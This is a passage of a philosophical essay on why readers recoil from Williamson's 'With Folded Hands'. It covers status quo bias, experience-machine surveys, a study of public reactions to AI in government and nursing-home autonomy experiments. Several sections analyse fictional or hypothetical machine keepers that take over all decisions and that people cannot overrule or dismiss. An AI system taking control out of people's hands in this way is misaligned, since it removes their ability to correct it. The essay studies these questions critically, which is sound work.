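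Which past alarms we count also matters. Much of what would shock the farmer is people doing as they please, while readers of Williamson object to people being unable to do so. The closest precedents are alarms about measures meant to protect people, and these alarms have a mixed record. Victorian crowds marched against compulsory smallpox vaccination, and drivers later denounced seat-belt laws, though both measures saved many lives. But people alarmed by asylums whose patients couldn't leave or complain were often right.

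### Doubts about the tests

Clarke also argues that Bostrom and Ord should have been clearer about the burden of proof they place on their opponents, that they overlooked a way to meet it, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought. The burden is easy to exaggerate. Someone who can't explain why the present level is best might still be right, and Bostrom and Ord claim only that the lack of an explanation is a reason for suspicion. They also acknowledge that opponents could accuse enthusiasts of the opposite bias, in favour of anything new.

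In 2007 Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science, made the more basic objection that human beings aren't sets of parameters we can optimize one at a time, without regard to their history. He also compared Bostrom and Ord's treatment of the burden of proof with the tactics of creationists, who demand absolute proof of evolution. Clarke rejects the comparison because creationists are trying to escape an overwhelming body of evidence, and nobody has a comparable body of evidence against enhancement.

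Nordmann's complaint about parameters is harder to dismiss. "The share of risks and decisions that a machine handles" covers both the timing of a car's brakes and the choice of whom to marry, though it sounds like one quantity. *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) adds that such things are interconnected, so a change that looks harmless by itself may have effects elsewhere that nobody notices until it is too late. Drawing on Kass's idea that feelings can contain wisdom people can't put into words, the essay argues that the dislike of change has survived because untested changes were so often dangerous, and that it deserves some respect even from people who can't defend it.

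This argument has the same weakness as Kass's, since an old and widespread feeling may still be a prejudice. It is more persuasive as advice about pace. If we can't predict what will happen when machines take over more of our lives, it is sensible to proceed slowly and keep the option of stopping. But someone could follow that advice and still believe that the resulting life would be excellent.

### Keeping what already exists

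The objections so far are mostly about whether Bostrom and Ord have a good way to detect an unjustified preference for the status quo. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) openly defended his own bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something better.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate Cohen's conservatism with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo could have destroyed it and used the same rare material to make an even more beautiful statue of Eve. Cohen would say we should keep *David*, because valuing the statue means valuing that particular thing, not just how beautiful it is. People also value things they have a special connection with, such as a wedding dress or an arthritic old dog, and wouldn't trade them for better ones. Cohen accepted that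 a large enough improvement could justify a replacement, though we should still regret what we lost.

Cohen's own dystopian intuition was about a man who gradually replaces his defective flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes. He called this a "ghastly scenario" and thought our reaction to it shows that everyone is conservative to some degree. Pugh and colleagues doubt that everybody would find it ghastly.

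In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) applies Cohen's principle to the reversal test. If both an increase and a decrease in human intelligence would destroy existing ways of life that have value, a person has some reason to oppose both, even without believing that the present level is the best possible. Nebel calls this a partial rescue, because the reason may not outweigh the benefits of the change. He compares the case to the Book of Job, in which God lets Satan destroy Job's children and later gives him ten more. A parent would have every reason to wish that the first children had lived, however delightful the new ones are.

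Nebel also cautions that being the status quo isn't in itself a reason to keep something. If a genie offered to switch British traffic to the right at no cost and with no accidents, Nebel thinks the mere existence of left-hand driving wouldn't count against accepting. Nor does the principle protect injustice or harm, because these have no value to preserve. Before the humanoids arrive, Two Rivers has some things worth keeping, such as Underhill whistling as he mends his screen door, and others that aren't, such as car crashes.

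Cohen's principle therefore gives the people of Two Rivers a reason to refuse the humanoids, but it gives little support to the claim that life with the humanoids would be bad. People could have reason to refuse even if the new life were slightly better than the old one, just as we would have reason to keep *David* even though *Eve* would be more beautiful. If readers recoil because they mourn ways of life they value, their feeling is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the life in the story is bad for the people living it.

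The principle also favours different societies at different times. In *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's book, Bader (2013) observes that once the replacement exists, it too is an existing thing of value. We would then have reason to dread the change beforehand and to be glad of it afterwards. A century after the humanoids arrive, people will have games, friendships and customs that depend on them, and Cohen's principle will then favour preserving those. Bader also asks whether we should have a matching bias against existing bad things. If so, we might keep exchanging each bad situation for a slightly worse one, just to be rid of the one we had, and end up utterly miserable.

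Pugh and colleagues suspect that shared history explains much of the appeal of Cohen's examples. If Michelangelo destroyed an *Eve* he had finished that morning so that he could make something better, we would mind much less. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, also finds problems with basing the reason to keep a thing on its existence or on our attitudes to it, and looks for a version that depends on what happens to the thing itself. Under any of these revisions, a reason to keep our present lives is still not evidence that other lives are bad.

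### A point on the scale or a change of kind

Bostrom and Ord extend their poisoned-water case to a series of disasters. Each time, a therapy offsets the damage, the poison later fades, and people end up cleverer than before. They challenge their critics to say when people should have stopped. We can imagine a similar series of illnesses. After each one, the machines have taken over a few more tasks, and nobody wants to dismantle them. Eventually the machines handle everything, as in Two Rivers, and anyone who approved of every step seems to have approved of that outcome too.

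Nebel describes an argument by the philosopher Larry Temkin that casts doubt on this kind of reasoning. In a very long life, two years of terrible torture seem better than four years of slightly milder torture, which seem better than eight years of something milder still. Continuing this way leads to a life with one extra mosquito bite a month. Each step seems to make the life worse, yet the mosquito bites are obviously better than the torture. Temkin concludes that "better than" may not carry over through a chain of comparisons. Philosophers who disagree have to say that we misjudged at least one step. Either way, approving each small increase in machine care doesn't commit anyone to approving the total.

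It is fairly clear how people could misjudge machine care, because the decisions they hand over aren't all alike. Someone might let machines handle 95% of her decisions, from the thermostat to her tax return, and still run her own life because she can take any of them back. Another person could be a captive after handing over only 5%, if those included where she lives and whom she sees. People can also hand over the decision about how much to hand over. A machine with total control makes that decision too, but it could have acquired it much earlier, while people were still driving and cooking for themselves.

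The amount of care therefore varies along a scale, and the reversal test works reasonably well on it. The power to take decisions back is a separate matter, though it also comes in degrees. A mortgage is hard to get out of, and one driver can't repeal a seat-belt law, although voters can. Few people would want every commitment to be easy to cancel, because promises would then be worth very little. But as long as people keep some of this power, they can discover that they have gone too far and go back. Losing the last of it is a change of kind, even if people reach that point by small steps, because only the keeper can then correct the mistake, and the humanoids don't think they have made one.

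Status quo bias is a good explanation for much of the discomfort readers feel about machines that drive, cook and mend doors, because those machines are new. It is a poorer explanation for their horror at a keeper nobody can dismiss. A machine keeper would be new, but people have lived under masters for a very long time, and many have tried to escape.

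## Experiments on comfortable lives, machine rule and exposure to fiction

Philosophers have tried to measure status quo bias in people's judgments of a comfortable life, but in the example they chose, no one looks after or controls the person living it. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asked whether people should spend their lives in a tank, connected to a machine that makes them feel as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend. He expected most of them to refuse. If a life can feel wonderful and still be worth refusing, then something besides how it feels matters, and hedonism is false.

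The machine and the humanoids take away almost opposite things. A woman in the tank chose to be there, but her friends aren't real and nobody will ever read her novel. In Two Rivers she would have real friends and real dinners and know where she was, but she couldn't leave, overrule the humanoids or go climbing. Someone could dread the tank and not mind Two Rivers, or the other way round, so a refusal to plug in tells us little directly about comfortable captivity. The experiments are still relevant because they test how far people's verdicts on a comfortable life depend on where they imagine starting from, whose life it is and what they would lose, all of which could also affect a reader of Williamson.

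### People who are already in the tank

In 2010 De Brigard reversed Nozick's offer. He asked students to imagine learning that they had always been in an experience machine, and to choose whether to stay or return to reality. About 24 students answered each version of the question. When reality meant waking up in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. When it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, students split evenly. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, found the even split very surprising, because the life in Monaco would be luxurious as well as real. In another version, students learned only that their real life was not at all like the one they knew, and 59% chose to stay.

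De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to abandon the life they have been living, whether it is real or virtual. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) mentions risk aversion alongside status quo bias. Risk aversion is relevant because an unfamiliar life is uncertain, even in Monaco.

When leaving the machine meant waking up in prison, 3 of 24 students chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives this 13% as the share of people who chose reality once they imagined being plugged in already, but it is mostly evidence that people don't want to go to prison. Even in the better versions, a person who starts in the machine may be biased in favour of it, so De Brigard's results are good evidence that the starting point matters but poor evidence of what an unbiased person would choose.

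Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias rather than reverse it. In August 2012 he surveyed first-year students in four classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing, giving each student one of seven versions of the case. Of the 79 students who read Nozick's version, 66 (84%) preferred reality. By Weijers's count, about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that ignored the terms of the case, such as a worry that the machine might break down.

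Weijers's most careful version is about a stranger named Boris, who has just learned that someone has been switching him between reality and a machine without his noticing. He has spent half his life in each, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one of them for good, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked students which choice would be best for Boris himself, leaving aside his family and society. Of the 77 who answered, 54.5% picked the machine.

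Opposition to the machine therefore fell from 84% to about 45%, but several things had changed at once. The choice was now for someone else, Boris, who already knew both lives and for whom the machine had worked well. Weijers had tried a narrower comparison in 2011 with philosophy and business students at Victoria University of Wellington. When a stranger was offered a place in a machine, 45 of 93 students (48%) thought he should take it. When the stranger had already spent half his life in one, 75 of 124 (60%) thought he should. The difference of about 12 percentage points just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and some of it may be due to the machine's good record rather than to removing the status quo. If these students are typical, status quo bias explains only a modest part of the resistance.

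The two rounds also happen to include a small test of control. In 2011 Weijers told students that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions". In 2012 he told them that people in the machine only felt as if they did. Support for putting Boris in the machine was 60% with real autonomy and 54.5% with only the feeling of it. With groups of this size, the difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that students cared much whether Boris's decisions were real. But the description was long and stressed pleasure, and many students may not have noticed the phrase. A resident of Two Rivers would also lack the *feeling* of making her own decisions, which people in Weijers's machine kept in both rounds.

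According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% of participants in Hindriks and Douven (2018) accepted Nozick's experience machine, but 53% accepted a pill that provided the pleasure. The encyclopedia treats the pill as a different thought experiment rather than a fairer version of Nozick's, because a person who takes it still sees the world as it is and just feels better than her situation warrants.

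That difference makes the pill more relevant to stories about keepers. The humanoids don't deceive the people of Two Rivers about their surroundings, and the citizens of *Brave New World* take soma in a real city with real colleagues. If about half of people will accept artificial contentment when they can keep the real world, readers horrified by Huxley's novel are probably reacting to more than soma. Unlike Huxley's citizens, though, the participants decided for themselves whether to take the pill, and nobody had conditioned them to want it.

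### Other people, and equal happiness

The philosopher Basil Smith objected in 2011 that De Brigard's students might have chosen to stay in the machine because they didn't want to lose the people they knew. A woman who turns down a life in Monaco because her husband won't be there isn't irrationally attached to the status quo. Smith ran his own version with a more varied group from two countries. He emphasized that anyone returning to reality would have to start a new life, and 71% of his participants chose to stay in the machine. Weijers accepted that lost relationships may have exaggerated the effect of status quo bias in De Brigard's results, but thought some of the bias would remain.

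Weijers later tested the point directly. His conference slides, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), describe a scenario set in 2062, in which the reader is riding a hovertube to town and is offered a permanent place in a machine. The machine serves one person at a time, and everyone the reader meets there will be an enhanced imitation. Among 140 American online workers, 42% said they should accept. Another 101 read the same text with an extra paragraph saying that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would never be in touch again. Of these, 68% said they should accept.

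The extra paragraph made reality lonelier without improving the machine, and opposition to the machine fell from 58% to 32%. Weijers described this as making reality about half as valuable, but opposition could have fallen this much even if everyone valued reality only slightly less, as long as many of them were already close to choosing the machine. The result does suggest that people who say they want to live in reality largely mean that they want to live among the people they love.

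Weijers also tested whether personal traits predicted people's answers. Those who had felt more depressed in the past week were more likely to accept the machine, as were those more interested in virtual reality. He warned that he had tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these links may be flukes. The link with depression would make sense, because a person whose life is going badly gives up less by leaving it for the machine.

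When Weijers asked about Boris, he made life in the machine far more enjoyable than life outside it. Rowland (2017) pointed out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the result therefore cannot be used to defend hedonism, because people who choose the machine may believe that living in reality is good for a person but that a lot of extra pleasure is better. De Brigard's figures are consistent with this explanation, since far more students preferred the machine to a miserable real life than preferred it to a pleasant one.

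To separate the two values, Rowland rewrote the Boris case so that Boris would be equally happy and live equally long whichever life he chose. Of 81 online workers, 73 said Boris should choose the real life. Seven of the eight who chose the machine either seemed to have ticked the wrong box or said the machine would be safer or more pleasant, contrary to the instructions.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the study badly flawed because Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. Rowland replies, fairly convincingly, that participants who thought it made no difference should have split about evenly between the boxes, and that only one of the 73 who chose reality gave an explanation that suggested indifference.

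A more damaging objection is that Boris gives up no pleasure by living the real life in Rowland's version. Someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should still choose that life for him, because there is a 1% chance that he gains something by it. So a vote of 73 to 8 shows that people think reality matters, but they might all think it matters very little. We can find out how much only by asking what they would give up for it, and opinion is divided in the versions that include this trade-off.

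| Study | People asked | The choice | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Brigard, 2010 | 24 students | Stay in the machine or wake up in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | About 24 students | Stay or wake up as a rich artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, 2011 | 93 students | A stranger's first move into the machine | 48% |
| Weijers, 2011 | 124 students | A stranger who has spent half his life in one | 60% |
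| Weijers, 2012 | 79 students | Nozick's own version | 16% |
| Weijers, 2012 | 77 students | A stranger who has spent half his life in one and only feels autonomous there | 54.5% |
| Rowland, 2017 | 81 online workers | A stranger who will be equally happy either way | 10% |
| Weijers, 2018 | 140 online workers | A personal machine in 2062 | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | 101 online workers | The same, with family and friends already in machines | 68% |

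Results range from 10% to 87%, so no single figure should be taken as the public's opinion of the experience machine. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, notes that hedonists have used the variation to deny any widespread intuition against their view. Their denial goes too far, given Rowland's result. Much of the variation is reasonable, because people should answer differently when the alternative is prison or when their families have left. The worrying variation comes from things that shouldn't matter, such as which life Boris is used to.

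Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help much. In 2018, Löhr gave several versions of the machine to philosophers and to other people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers were only slightly more consistent. Among those who preferred reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others had imagined the case incorrectly in some way. For example, one philosopher refused to plug in because his girlfriend would be sad.

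The participants were mostly students and online workers in English-speaking countries, so we can't tell from the figures whether people elsewhere would answer the same way. Comparing cultures would be more informative than surveying more Americans, because most of the participants, like the writers who recoiled from comfortable captivity, came from places that admire self-reliance.

Researchers could easily adapt the Boris case to a keeper. Suppose Boris has spent half his life in a gentler Two Rivers, without surgery or deception, and half in our world. One group of participants would learn that he would be equally happy in either, and another that he would be much happier in Two Rivers. If people followed the same pattern as with the machine, nearly everyone in the first group would choose our world, but many in the second would choose Two Rivers. They might find Two Rivers easier to accept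 than the tank, because Boris could keep his real friends, or harder, because he would know that he wasn't in charge. The machine experiments can't settle which effect is larger, since people in the tank never notice that they have lost anything.

### Machines in charge of taxes, benefits and bail

The nearest experiment on how people react to a machine they know is in charge concerns government offices. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, describe AI in public administration as delegation, in which a principal gives a task to an agent it can't fully supervise. Usually the principal worries that the agent is lazy or selfish. An AI system needn't be either, but its competence creates a problem, because the more an agent's ability exceeds the principal's, the harder it is for the principal to check the agent's work or overrule it.

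Wuttke and colleagues expected three problems to bother people. Citizens may not be able to understand how an AI system decides, the state may lose the staff and skills it would need to take the job back, and a person who gets an unfair decision may have no effective way to challenge it. The people of Two Rivers face extreme forms of all three with the humanoids.

The researchers recruited 1,201 people in Britain through an online panel and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each participant read three short descriptions, one each about tax administration, welfare benefits and assessing the risk of releasing someone on bail. A random draw determined whether each description showed human officials doing the job, an AI system doing it with clear benefits, or an AI system with the same benefits and one of the three difficulties. Participants couldn't move on for 30 seconds. They then rated, among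 other things, how much they agreed that the country was losing control over important government decisions, and how much they agreed that "anonymous forces" beyond their control made decisions that affected their lives.

| Description | Perceived loss of control, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | About 4.5 |
| AI with benefits, decisions hard to challenge | 5.36 |
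| AI with benefits, decisions hard to understand | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, state can no longer do without it | 5.43 |

Wuttke and colleagues also asked about trust in government. When people read only about the benefits of AI, their trust rose from 3.21 to 3.71, even though they felt less in control. The same people can welcome a good service and feel that it has taken something from them, which is close to how Two Rivers first responds to the humanoids. The researchers call the danger "failure by success", because early benefits encourage governments to hand more over to AI, and citizens learn later that the arrangement is hard to reverse. When people read about any of the three difficulties, trust fell below its level under human officials, and about two thirds or more wanted the state to use less AI.

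These results seem to fit the suspicion that people mind unaccountable power much more than machines. Introducing a useful AI system raised perceived loss of control by 0.36 points. Adding a paragraph about being unable to do without it raised the score by about another 0.9, so on this reading the machine itself accounted for less than a third of the total increase.

But the experiment can't establish this, because no group read about *human* officials whose decisions were impossible to understand, challenge or reverse. Bureaucracies like that exist, and people might have rated them at 5.4 too, or higher or lower, so we can't say how much of the reaction depends on the decision-maker being a machine.

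The three difficulties also produced almost identical scores, which is suspicious. If people mainly feared getting trapped, the paragraph about dependence should have had a larger effect than the one about opaque decisions. In a pretest with 301 people, each paragraph did change the specific belief it targeted. For example, people who read about dependence agreed much more strongly that the government could no longer function without AI. Even so, any worrying paragraph might have raised the score by a similar amount.

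One of the two control statements may also have favoured a high score. A computer program is closer to an "anonymous force" than a tax officer who signs her letters, so people could have agreed with the statement just because it described the new arrangement correctly. People can also feel less in control of their government without judging their lives to be worse. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the psychological claim that people notice and dislike losing control, even when a machine serves them well, than for the value judgment.

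People who say they would feel powerless under machine authority may in practice obey a machine or take advantage of a benevolent one, and neither behaviour looks much like horror. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon point to studies in which many participants obeyed a robot boss that an experimenter was secretly controlling. In other studies, people cooperated less with a benevolent machine than with another person, because they thought it was acceptable to exploit a machine.

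### Whether fiction produces the reaction

Everyone who answers a survey about machine rule has probably seen a film about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives *The Matrix* as an example of how this could distort answers about the experience machine, since the film presents a similar choice between comfort and reality. In the film, machines have enslaved humanity after defeating it in a war, whereas in Nozick's later version of the thought experiment, friendly aliens run the machines. Someone who thinks of *The Matrix* may therefore refuse to plug in because they don't want to be enslaved.

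Weijers describes how this could happen without anyone noticing. When people face something new, the brain quickly compares it with stored experiences, uses the closest matches to predict what will come next, and produces a good or bad feeling about the prediction. Irrelevant details of the remembered experiences contribute to that feeling, even when a philosopher has kept an imaginary case short to exclude such details. If this account is right, a plain description of a kind machine keeper is especially open to this interference, because nobody has lived with such a keeper and the closest match will often be a memory of childhood, a hospital, or a story.

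It isn't always clear which responses are interference. When students told Weijers that the experience machine seemed scary or unnatural, he classed this as overactive imagination. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that artificiality was one of Nozick's reasons for refusing to plug in. Similarly, a reader who finds the humanoids sinister may be reacting to a remembered film or to the fact that nobody can stop them.

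In *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), Calvert Jones and Celia Paris tested whether dystopian stories change political attitudes. Across three experiments, they gave some participants passages and film scenes from series such as *The Hunger Games*, in which a rich capital makes children from poorer districts fight to the death on television. Afterwards these participants were roughly 8 percentage points more likely than others to say that radical political action, including violence, could be justified. Neither scenes from a violent action film nor news coverage of real protests had the same effect. Jones and Paris found no evidence that the stories reduced trust in government.

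The experiments show that a small amount of fiction can shift a moral judgment, at least briefly. The shift can also be fairly specific, since the stories didn't lower people's trust, as they should have if they had just put people in a bad mood. But the government in *The Hunger Games* is cruel and most of its subjects are hungry, so the experiments don't show how stories about kind rulers affect people's judgments.

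An effect of that size would weaken the evidence from a recoil but not eliminate it. The reader described earlier recoils from 90% of bad lives and 20% of harmless ones, so if a life is equally likely to be bad or harmless, her recoil raises the probability that it is bad to about 82%. Suppose dystopian fiction makes her recoil from 28% of harmless lives instead, and from the same share of bad ones. Her recoil would then raise the probability to about 76%. But the experiments measured the effect of a single sitting. Someone who has watched machines turn on people in films since the age of ten may have had much more exposure, and researchers can't arrange for a control group to grow up without films.

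*Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), by Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, describes a survey experiment on Americans' attitudes to autonomous weapons. Respondents who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to such weapons, but the films may not be the cause, since people who enjoy them may differ from others in many ways. Adding references to popular films to arguments against "killer robots" didn't make the arguments more persuasive. Mentioning the *Terminator* may have little effect on people the film has already influenced, or it may have little effect on anyone.

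One could test Williamson's influence directly by randomly assigning people to read "With Folded Hands", a Culture story or something unrelated. A week later, they would judge several plainly described lives, ranging from life in a house with good smoke alarms to life in a town with keepers nobody can dismiss. If Williamson's readers became more hostile to every life on the list, including the one with smoke alarms, his story would have made them worse judges, because they would be rejecting harmless lives more often. If they became more hostile only to life under the keepers, his story might have made them better at telling the lives apart.

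### Testing a life nobody has lived

Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, argue that researchers should run many more experiments on technologies that don't exist yet. These experiments would place people in a controlled simulation of a possible future and measure what they think and do, much as a novelist imagines how people would behave there. They cite the science fiction writer Frederik Pohl, who repeated the remark that a good science fiction story should predict the traffic jam and not the car. Society usually learns about such side effects after a technology is in place, when it is too late to change much.

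Their own research on self-driving cars shows what such experiments can find. In 2016 they asked people how a car should behave when it can't avoid hitting someone. People wanted cars in general to save as many lives as possible, but wanted a car they bought themselves to protect its passengers. A later version collected over 40 million decisions from around the world. Readers of Williamson could be tested for a similar gap between their views as citizens and as customers. They might condemn Two Rivers as a society but sign the humanoids' contract for an elderly parent who keeps falling.

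Rahwan and colleagues identify three threats to the validity of this research. Participants may not behave as real users of the technology would. People are bad at predicting how they will feel even in familiar situations, and an unfamiliar technology makes prediction harder. Researchers may also describe the technology wrongly. Twenty years ago, surveys asked people how comfortable they were with using nanotechnology to improve the mind, but the field didn't develop in that direction. Finally, society may change before the technology arrives. The COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, made people more willing to accept care robots.

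Each threat is severe for surveys about life under a beneficent AI. Participants would have to predict how they would feel after twenty years of expert care, though many people misjudge how they will feel after moving house. Researchers would have to decide what the AI is like, and if they pictured something like the humanoids, their results would be about the humanoids. People who grew up with a beneficent AI might also have different values from today's participants.

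The threats are most serious for the claim that people would reject such a life if they found themselves living it, because that is a prediction about how future people will feel and behave. Smith made a similar complaint about the experience machine, arguing that nobody filling in a questionnaire is in the state of mind of a person facing the real decision. Defenders of the experiments have answered that a calm person may judge better than a frightened one. That is a reasonable defence of using the experiments to judge whether the life would be good, but not of using them to predict what people would do.

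Researchers can reduce the first threat by making the simulation more realistic. Written descriptions leave out many details, and Rahwan and colleagues warn that participants may fill the gaps with science fiction they already know. A working imitation of a future app leaves fewer gaps, and a virtual-reality scene or a robot with a hidden operator leaves fewer still. In more expensive simulations, volunteers have lived in isolated habitats to imitate a mission to Mars. But when a simulation is very vivid, participants may respond to the experimenter's own picture of the future. For example, a laboratory version of Two Rivers with black, gliding machines would reproduce Williamson's bias.

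Realism does little to reduce the other threats, so Rahwan and colleagues recommend choosing topics carefully. They prefer technologies that at least exist as small prototypes, effects that appear quickly, and changes of moderate size. They doubt that anyone can run a good experiment on technologies that would transform everything at once. They advise researchers interested in AI to study narrower applications, such as self-driving cars or automated medical triage, rather than "civilization-changing scenarios". A world in which machines look after everyone permanently is almost exactly the kind of topic they would avoid.

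Their advice would still allow a study of the smaller parts. Volunteers could spend a month in flats where a system plans the meals, sets the bedtimes and locks away the sharp knives. Half could overrule the system whenever they liked and half could not, and neither group would know about the other. If both groups got the same food, sleep and company, any difference in how they felt would be due mainly to the power to overrule. Comparing the first week with the last would give some idea of whether people get used to losing that power or come to resent it more.

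A month is short, and the volunteers would know that they were going home. Research ethics also require that people be able to withdraw at any time, so even those who couldn't overrule the system could leave. People have lived under keepers they could not leave, but only in places that no ethics committee would approve or in institutions meant to care for them.

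## Well-being: whether being cared for without control is bad for people

A nursing home can be warm, clean and kindly staffed and still decide when residents get up, what they eat and whether they go out. Many residents dislike this, but some are glad to have someone else worry for them. Those contented residents are the harder case for anyone who recoils from "With Folded Hands", because the dystopian intuition is about people who are comfortable and content.

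### What the theories imply about a contented captive

Suppose a woman lives happily in a gentler Two Rivers, without surgery or deception, though she still can't leave or overrule the machines. A hedonist has to say that her life is going well, because captivity could be bad for her only by making her feel worse, and it doesn't. So if readers are right that her life is bad, hedonism is false.

The simplest desire theory implies, as hedonism does, that her captivity isn't bad for her, since she wants to stay and she is staying. But she may want this only because she has never had anything else. An **adaptive preference** is one formed by adjusting to limited options, so satisfying it may not show that a person's life is going well. The philosopher Jon Elster's example is the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Many desire theorists therefore count only what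 a person would want if she were well informed. Her captivity would then be bad for her if she would want more control once she knew what having it was like. But she might try running her own life for a year, find it exhausting, and ask for the humanoids back, in which case the intuition would count against this theory too.

An objective-list theory implies that captivity is bad for a well-cared-for character only if the list includes running one's own life, or something that depends on it. Even then, losing control makes her life worse in one respect, but it could still be good overall. She may also have escaped poverty and an early death. Readers who call her whole life bad are assuming that the loss of control outweighs these benefits, which doesn't follow from a list of goods alone.

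In the 1990s, the philosopher L. W. Sumner proposed as a compromise that happiness counts toward a person's well-being only if it is informed and her own. Sledge's happiness would not count, because the humanoids produced it by operating on him, but the woman's might, depending on how they brought her up.

This dispute is hard to settle with evidence about real people. Psychologists can find out whether people who lose control become sad, listless or ill. If people do, a hedonist can agree that captivity is bad for them, and can explain readers' recoil as a reasonable doubt that anyone would stay content under the humanoids. Stronger evidence that people need control to be happy therefore gives more support to readers' suspicion of Two Rivers, but makes that suspicion weaker evidence against hedonism. To separate the theories, we would need to find people who lost control, felt fine and were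 worse off anyway. We can't identify them with a happiness questionnaire or from the experience-machine results, which vary too much with the wording.

### Houseplants and visitors

In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suggested that many nursing-home residents are in poor condition partly because they have almost no decisions to make. If so, giving some decisions back should help. The World Database of Happiness, in *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, describes how they tested this at a home in Hamden, Connecticut. They chose two floors with similar residents and assigned the treatments by lot. At a meeting on each floor, the home's administrator told fourth-floor residents that they were responsible for themselves, and second-floor residents that the staff were responsible for them. Fourth-floor residents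 also got some choices to make and a plant to look after. Second-floor residents got plants too, but the staff looked after them.

Three weeks later, people on the fourth floor had improved more in alertness, activity and general well-being than people on the second. Average happiness had risen from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fallen from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. These changes are small and come from 45 people, about half of those the researchers hoped to include.

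Eighteen months on, nurses' ratings still favoured the fourth floor, but the study became famous for its result on deaths. According to Green (2014), a psychologist who reworked the figures, 7 of the 47 residents in the responsibility group had died (15%), against 13 of the 44 in the other group (30%). Hall's *Hotels and houseplants* describes a correction, made a year after publication, to the z-score, which measures how far a result lies from what we would expect by chance. It should have been 1.73, not 3.14. If the treatment had no effect on deaths, a gap this large would still occur about 8% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

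The clinical psychologist James Coyne, writing in Science-Based Medicine, considers the effect on deaths probably spurious, and Hall concludes that there wasn't one. Hall's conclusion is too strong, because missing the 5% significance threshold doesn't show that a treatment did nothing, especially in a study of 91 people. But the 8% figure overstates the evidence for an effect, because Langer and Rodin randomly assigned whole floors, so in effect they compared one floor with one other floor. Hall points out that the fourth floor may have had fitter residents, nicer staff or more sunshine. Counting the residents more carefully won't separate these from the effect of the administrator's talk.

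Control may not have been what helped, either. McKnight's *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* mentions Coyne's view that people with plants or pets may do better because they change their habits. Somebody with a plant, for example, has to get up and fetch water. *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)*, another entry in the happiness database, has a similar problem. In that experiment on 40 nursing-home residents in Ohio, an administrator urged one group to make their own decisions and put them in charge of a bird feeder at the window. She told another group that the staff were responsible for their happiness. Residents with a feeder might have become happier because they were in charge of it, or because they liked the birds.

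Richard Schulz ran a better-designed experiment in 1976 with about 40 people in a retirement home, assigning individuals rather than floors to four groups. College students visited three of the groups. Residents in the first group decided when the student came and how long the visit lasted. The second group had no say but knew the schedule in advance, the third got visits at random, and the fourth got none. The residents who controlled their visits ended up healthier, happier and more active than those with random visits or none, but the residents who only knew the schedule did about as well as those with control. This weakens the study as evidence against the humanoids, because they are extremely predictable.

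Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the residents two to three and a half years after the visits ended. Those who had benefited had declined steeply, while the others had stayed about the same. Each group started with only about ten people, so a few illnesses could have produced much of this pattern. If the pattern was real, those who declined may have been worse off for having had something good and lost it. Residents of the fourth floor in Hamden, whose gains seemed to last, had been told that they were responsible for themselves from then on. Schulz's residents had control only over the visits, which ended when the students left.

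Together, the experiments make it somewhat more likely that frail people in institutions do better when they have some decisions to make. They are too small to support a much stronger conclusion, and none of them tested what happens when people who are used to having control lose it, as they do under the humanoids.

### Autonomy as a need

Self-determination theory, which the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, holds that everyone needs autonomy, competence and close relationships. On this theory, people without autonomy suffer whether or not they want it, just as sailors without vitamin C got scurvy whether or not they had heard of vitamins. The theory therefore predicts that captivity does the contented captive some harm, even if she has never wished for control.

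In 2015, Beiwen Chen and colleagues studied 1,051 young people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. In all four countries, people who felt more autonomous tended to report greater well-being. The link was about as strong among people who said they didn't much want autonomy, as we would expect if autonomy is a need rather than a preference. A 2018 meta-analysis of American and East Asian studies by Shi Yu, Chantal Levesque-Bristol and Yukiko Maeda found a moderate correlation between autonomy and well-being in both regions. These results are some evidence against the idea that losing autonomy bothers only people raised to admire self-reliance.

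These links between autonomy and well-being are correlations, though. Cheerful people may feel freer, and when the same person answers questionnaires on both, her mood that day will affect both sets of answers. Critics have also doubted that autonomy matters in the same way everywhere. In a 1999 experiment, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper gave American children puzzles to solve. Children of European descent were most motivated when they had chosen the task themselves, while Asian American children were most motivated when they believed their mothers had chosen it.

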